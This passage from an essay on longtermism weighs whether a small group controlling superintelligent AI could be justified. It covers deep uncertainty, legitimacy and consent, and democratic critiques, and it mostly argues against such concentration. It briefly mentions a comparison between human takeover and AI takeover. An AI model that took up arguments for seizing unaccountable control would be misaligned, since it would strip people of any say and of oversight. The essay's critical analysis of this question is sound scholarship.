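*Deep uncertainty* means having no good basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that expected value is least reliable under deep uncertainty, and that putting numbers on a guess can make it look scientific. The paper points out that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. Nobody has observed a world run by a small group with superintelligent AI, so the 5 points assigned to terrible futures could as easily be 0.5 or 30.

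Deep uncertainty might favour choices that people can reverse. Suppose the future is worth 100, and permanent concentration of control is equally likely to raise or lower that value by 10. Choosing it now gains nothing on average. If people could wait until they knew which was true, they would choose it only when it helped and would gain 5 on average. Waiting is worthwhile if its expected harm is less than 5, which is roughly the harm from adding a 5% risk of extinction.

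This argument counts against concentrating power, because a society that shares power can usually concentrate it later, but nobody can make an unaccountable group give it back. It also counts against letting a dangerous technology spread, which is just as hard to undo. It therefore favours arrangements that restrict the technology and allow the people who control it to be replaced. The argument fails if the danger will arrive before people can learn much, or if nobody can maintain the restrictions in the meantime.

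The long-run benefit of preventing extinction is also uncertain. Schmidt and Barrett explain that it may depend on the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high for the next century or so and then becomes very low. If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, a civilisation that survived this century would last about four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percentage points would then add only about 40 years to humanity's expected future.

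Concentrating control would achieve much more if the group kept the risk low for thousands of years. To do that, the group would have to stay in power that long or hand power to others who could also keep the risk low. People may then have to live with the group's mistakes for as long as the protection lasts.

### Legitimacy, consent and equality

A small group might make a good decision for the whole world without having the right to make it. Schmidt and Barrett describe three common accounts of what gives a government the right to rule: people consent to it, it acts through a fair democratic procedure, or it can justify its laws to all the reasonable people it governs. A group that seized control and answered to nobody would probably fail on all three.

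Control by nine people would also violate political equality, since the other eight billion would have no say in the future. On the republican account of freedom, people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used, as with a slave whose master is kind.

Longtermists can reply with what Schmidt and Barrett call the *stakes-sensitivity argument*, which holds that when the stakes are high enough, the consequences of a decision largely outweigh other moral considerations. Decisions about the far future might affect trillions of lives, so their consequences should largely determine what institutions do. Most people accept similar reasoning in emergencies. During a flood, for example, a government may take private boats for rescues without waiting for a vote.

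A flood ends and the owners get their boats back, but the far future will be at stake for as long as humanity survives, so a council could always claim that the emergency wasn't over. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a perpetual state of emergency should alarm even longtermists, because it could lead to permanent totalitarian rule. The emergency argument may justify breaking a rule to prevent an immediate catastrophe, but it is a much weaker reason to end everyone else's share in government.

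The council might claim to represent future people, who can't vote. The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that decisions made for future people can't be democratically legitimate, because those people can't authorise them. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, doubts that representatives always need authorisation. This might help defend an official who speaks for future generations, but it does little for the council, which would also rule billions of living people whose authorisation it could have sought.

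Gregory and Maheshwari think even longtermist reforms within a democracy conflict with democratic government. They argue that longtermist institutions need to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, give authority to experts, resist pressure from voters, and put future people's interests first. For example, if people in 2025 required a 90% majority to change rules on AI safety, most citizens in 2075 might want different rules and be unable to get them. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that the benefits might justify this, but want longtermists to admit what democracy would lose.

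Gregory and Maheshwari's criticism seems too strong for modest reforms, since voters can still elect people who will undo Canada's pension reform or abolish the post of Welsh commissioner. But a small group with a thousand-year plan would need all five features they criticize.

### An excuse for anyone who trusts their own values

The break-even calculation is also dangerous because would-be rulers can supply their own numbers. Suppose ten factions each believe that their own rule would keep 99% of the future's value, and that any other faction's rule would keep only 50%. By their own estimates, all ten pass the 89% test and conclude that they should seize power, yet nine of the ten would consider any particular takeover a mistake. Even if one of the factions really would govern well, a test that justifies a takeover by every confident faction is a bad guide to action.

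People who act on such a calculation are also unlikely to be typical. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that anyone who decides to take over is probably less moral than average. Suppose 5% of people would create a terrible future if they gained control, and that they are three times as likely as others to try. They would then make up about 14% of those who try. If everyone who tried were equally likely to succeed, the value needed from the other futures would rise from 99% to 119%, given extinction risks of 20% and 10%.

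Many of the people who would create a terrible future would say they aren't among the 14%, and some would believe it, so even a sincere and careful person's confidence that he isn't one of them isn't enough to rule it out. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about ideas. They think the goal of protecting an enormously valuable future could be misused as easily as communism was. Marx never meant communism to justify brutal dictatorship, but Stalin and others used it that way.

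### The democratic criticism of longtermism

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the *techno-utopian approach* to existential risk. This approach combines strong longtermism and total utilitarianism with *transhumanism*, the view that it is valuable for humans to explore new, technologically enhanced ways of living. They argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

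Moral views can be built into definitions. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. A council that used this definition would refuse to consider never building a dangerous technology, though many of the people it governed might prefer that to either letting the technology spread or leaving it under the control of a small group.

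Cremer and Kemp also fear that warnings of extinction will encourage governments to take emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war helped to justify giving the US president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. This correlation gives no support to the idea that emergency powers save lives, though it doesn't prove that they caused deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly for other reasons.

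Some writers recommend that assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on policies to reduce existential risk, and that such policies wait for wider public approval. They argue that the future concerns everyone, that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill a large share of them. Schmidt and Barrett add that diversity improves decisions only if the people involved are competent enough. They also suggest that nobody may be very competent to plan for the far future, in which case experts would have little advantage over other people.

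Some longtermists agree that governments shouldn't impose longtermism on the public. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley accept that a policy based on strong longtermism could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They think democracies would rightly find this unacceptable, and that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

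One calculation, based on published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, gives at least a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, cutting that 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for the whole country.

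Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy like this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. If they are right, planners can get most of the protection by persuading voters to protect themselves, and overruling voters would gain much less than advocates of concentrated control assume. Voters who gave presidents no credit for disaster preparedness may still be hard to persuade.

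Another reply is that majority rule leaves out most of the people affected by decisions about extinction, because they haven't been born yet. One commenter complained that Cremer and Kemp never discuss how hard it would be to include future generations in democratic decisions. The criticism is fair, but concentrating power wouldn't give future generations a vote either.

Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* also describes how other researchers received the paper. (EA is effective altruism, the movement behind much longtermist research.) More than twenty people reviewed drafts, and many engaged carefully with the arguments. But some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending the few large donors who support the field. In replies to the post, MacAskill offered to help fund more criticism of longtermism, and several grant-makers said they wouldn't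 hold the paper against its authors.

The donors may have been sincere, but people who depended on them were still afraid to criticise ideas they thought the donors favoured. These people could at least look for money elsewhere or take jobs in another field. If a small group controlled the world's most important technology, its critics might have nowhere else to find money or work.
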